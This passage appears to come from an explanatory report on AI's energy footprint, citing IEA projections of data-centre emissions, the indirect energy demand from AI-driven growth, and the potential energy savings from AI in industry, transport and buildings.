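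The November outlook's projections are similar. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that emissions will grow by 70% while electricity use doubles, so emissions per kilowatt-hour will fall by about 15%. Emissions would rise from roughly 175 to 180 million tonnes to about 300 million tonnes in 2030. In April 2025, the agency did not expect emissions to reach that level until 2035. Emissions depend heavily on where developers build. By 2030, gas will supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States and coal nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, while renewables will supply about 70% in the European Union.

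Onsite gas plants could push emissions much higher. BNEF estimates that all the gas plants planned at American data centres would emit 345 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035, about as much as the IEA projects for every data centre in the world. The IEA's projection therefore holds only if developers abandon most of those plants or run them much less than planned.

### If AI speeds up economic growth

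AI could also raise energy use outside data centres. If it makes workers more productive, people will earn more and buy more goods, travel and heating. The IEA worked with the OECD to estimate, task by task, how much AI could raise productivity, then modelled the effect on energy. It found that world energy demand in 2035 would be 1% to 4% higher with an AI-driven boost to growth than without it, depending on how widely companies adopt AI.

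Energy demand grows less than the economy because the gains go mostly to rich countries' knowledge-based services, such as finance and software, which use little energy per dollar earned. As a made-up example, if AI raised world output by 5% and each 1% of extra output took 0.4% more energy, energy demand would rise by 2%. If the same growth came from steel and cement, demand would rise much more.

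The estimate would be too low if AI-driven robots led to a boom in manufacturing and construction. It would be too high if AI's benefits to individual workers failed to show up in the wider economy, as happened for years with earlier technologies. The agency says energy policy and technology affect demand far more than the boost to growth does.

The agency's figures imply that the world's final energy use, the energy that reaches homes, vehicles and factories, is about 450 exajoules (EJ; one exajoule is 278 TWh). The low end of the range, one per cent of that, is 4.5 EJ, slightly more than the 4.3 EJ of electricity that all data centres use in the Base Case for 2035. AI's indirect effect on energy demand could therefore be as large as its direct effect.

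### Savings of 13.5 exajoules

AI can also save energy. The IEA calculates that known uses of AI in industry, transport and buildings could save 13.5 EJ in 2035, about 3% of final energy use and more than Indonesia uses in a year. In Brazil, for instance, an AI tool forecasts the temperature inside a steelmaker's blast furnaces so that operators can use less fuel. For its estimate, the IEA assumes that whole sectors achieve the savings seen in examples like this.

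The 13.5 EJ figure is an estimate of what would happen if everyone adopted tools that some companies already use, not a prediction that they will. Spencer and colleagues write that most successes so far are individual case studies, and the first companies to adopt a tool are often the ones with the most to gain from it.

In the agency's 2025 survey of energy companies, more named a lack of digital skills than anything else as the greatest barrier to using AI and digital technologies in their daily operations. Hiring data support this answer. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of AI professionals in utilities, oil, gas and mining was 40% lower than in fields such as finance, education and technology. But the survey was about employment, which may have led respondents to think of skills first. It also asked for only one barrier, so the answers rank the obstacles but don't show how much energy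 removing each one would save.

Security requirements and a lack of data are also barriers to using AI. Only 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10% to 15% of its gas meters are smart meters that can supply data automatically. About a quarter of cars have a digital connection. Countries with policies to open up electricity data account for only a tenth of the world's electricity. Grid operators have to keep their control systems secure, which limits the data they can share and the software they can connect.

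If companies and households achieved about a third of the potential energy savings, they would save as much energy as data centres use in 2035 in the Base Case, not counting the fuel lost in generating the electricity. Rebound effects would raise the share needed to match that use.

These savings should not be credited to the data centre boom, however. Many of the tools that save energy are small, specialised models, which the IEA says typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the large general-purpose models behind most of the growth in demand. Some techniques carry over between the two kinds of model, and engineers increasingly use large language models in their work. But a steelmaker could get most of the savings from a better-run furnace without any of the gigawatt-scale sites now under construction.
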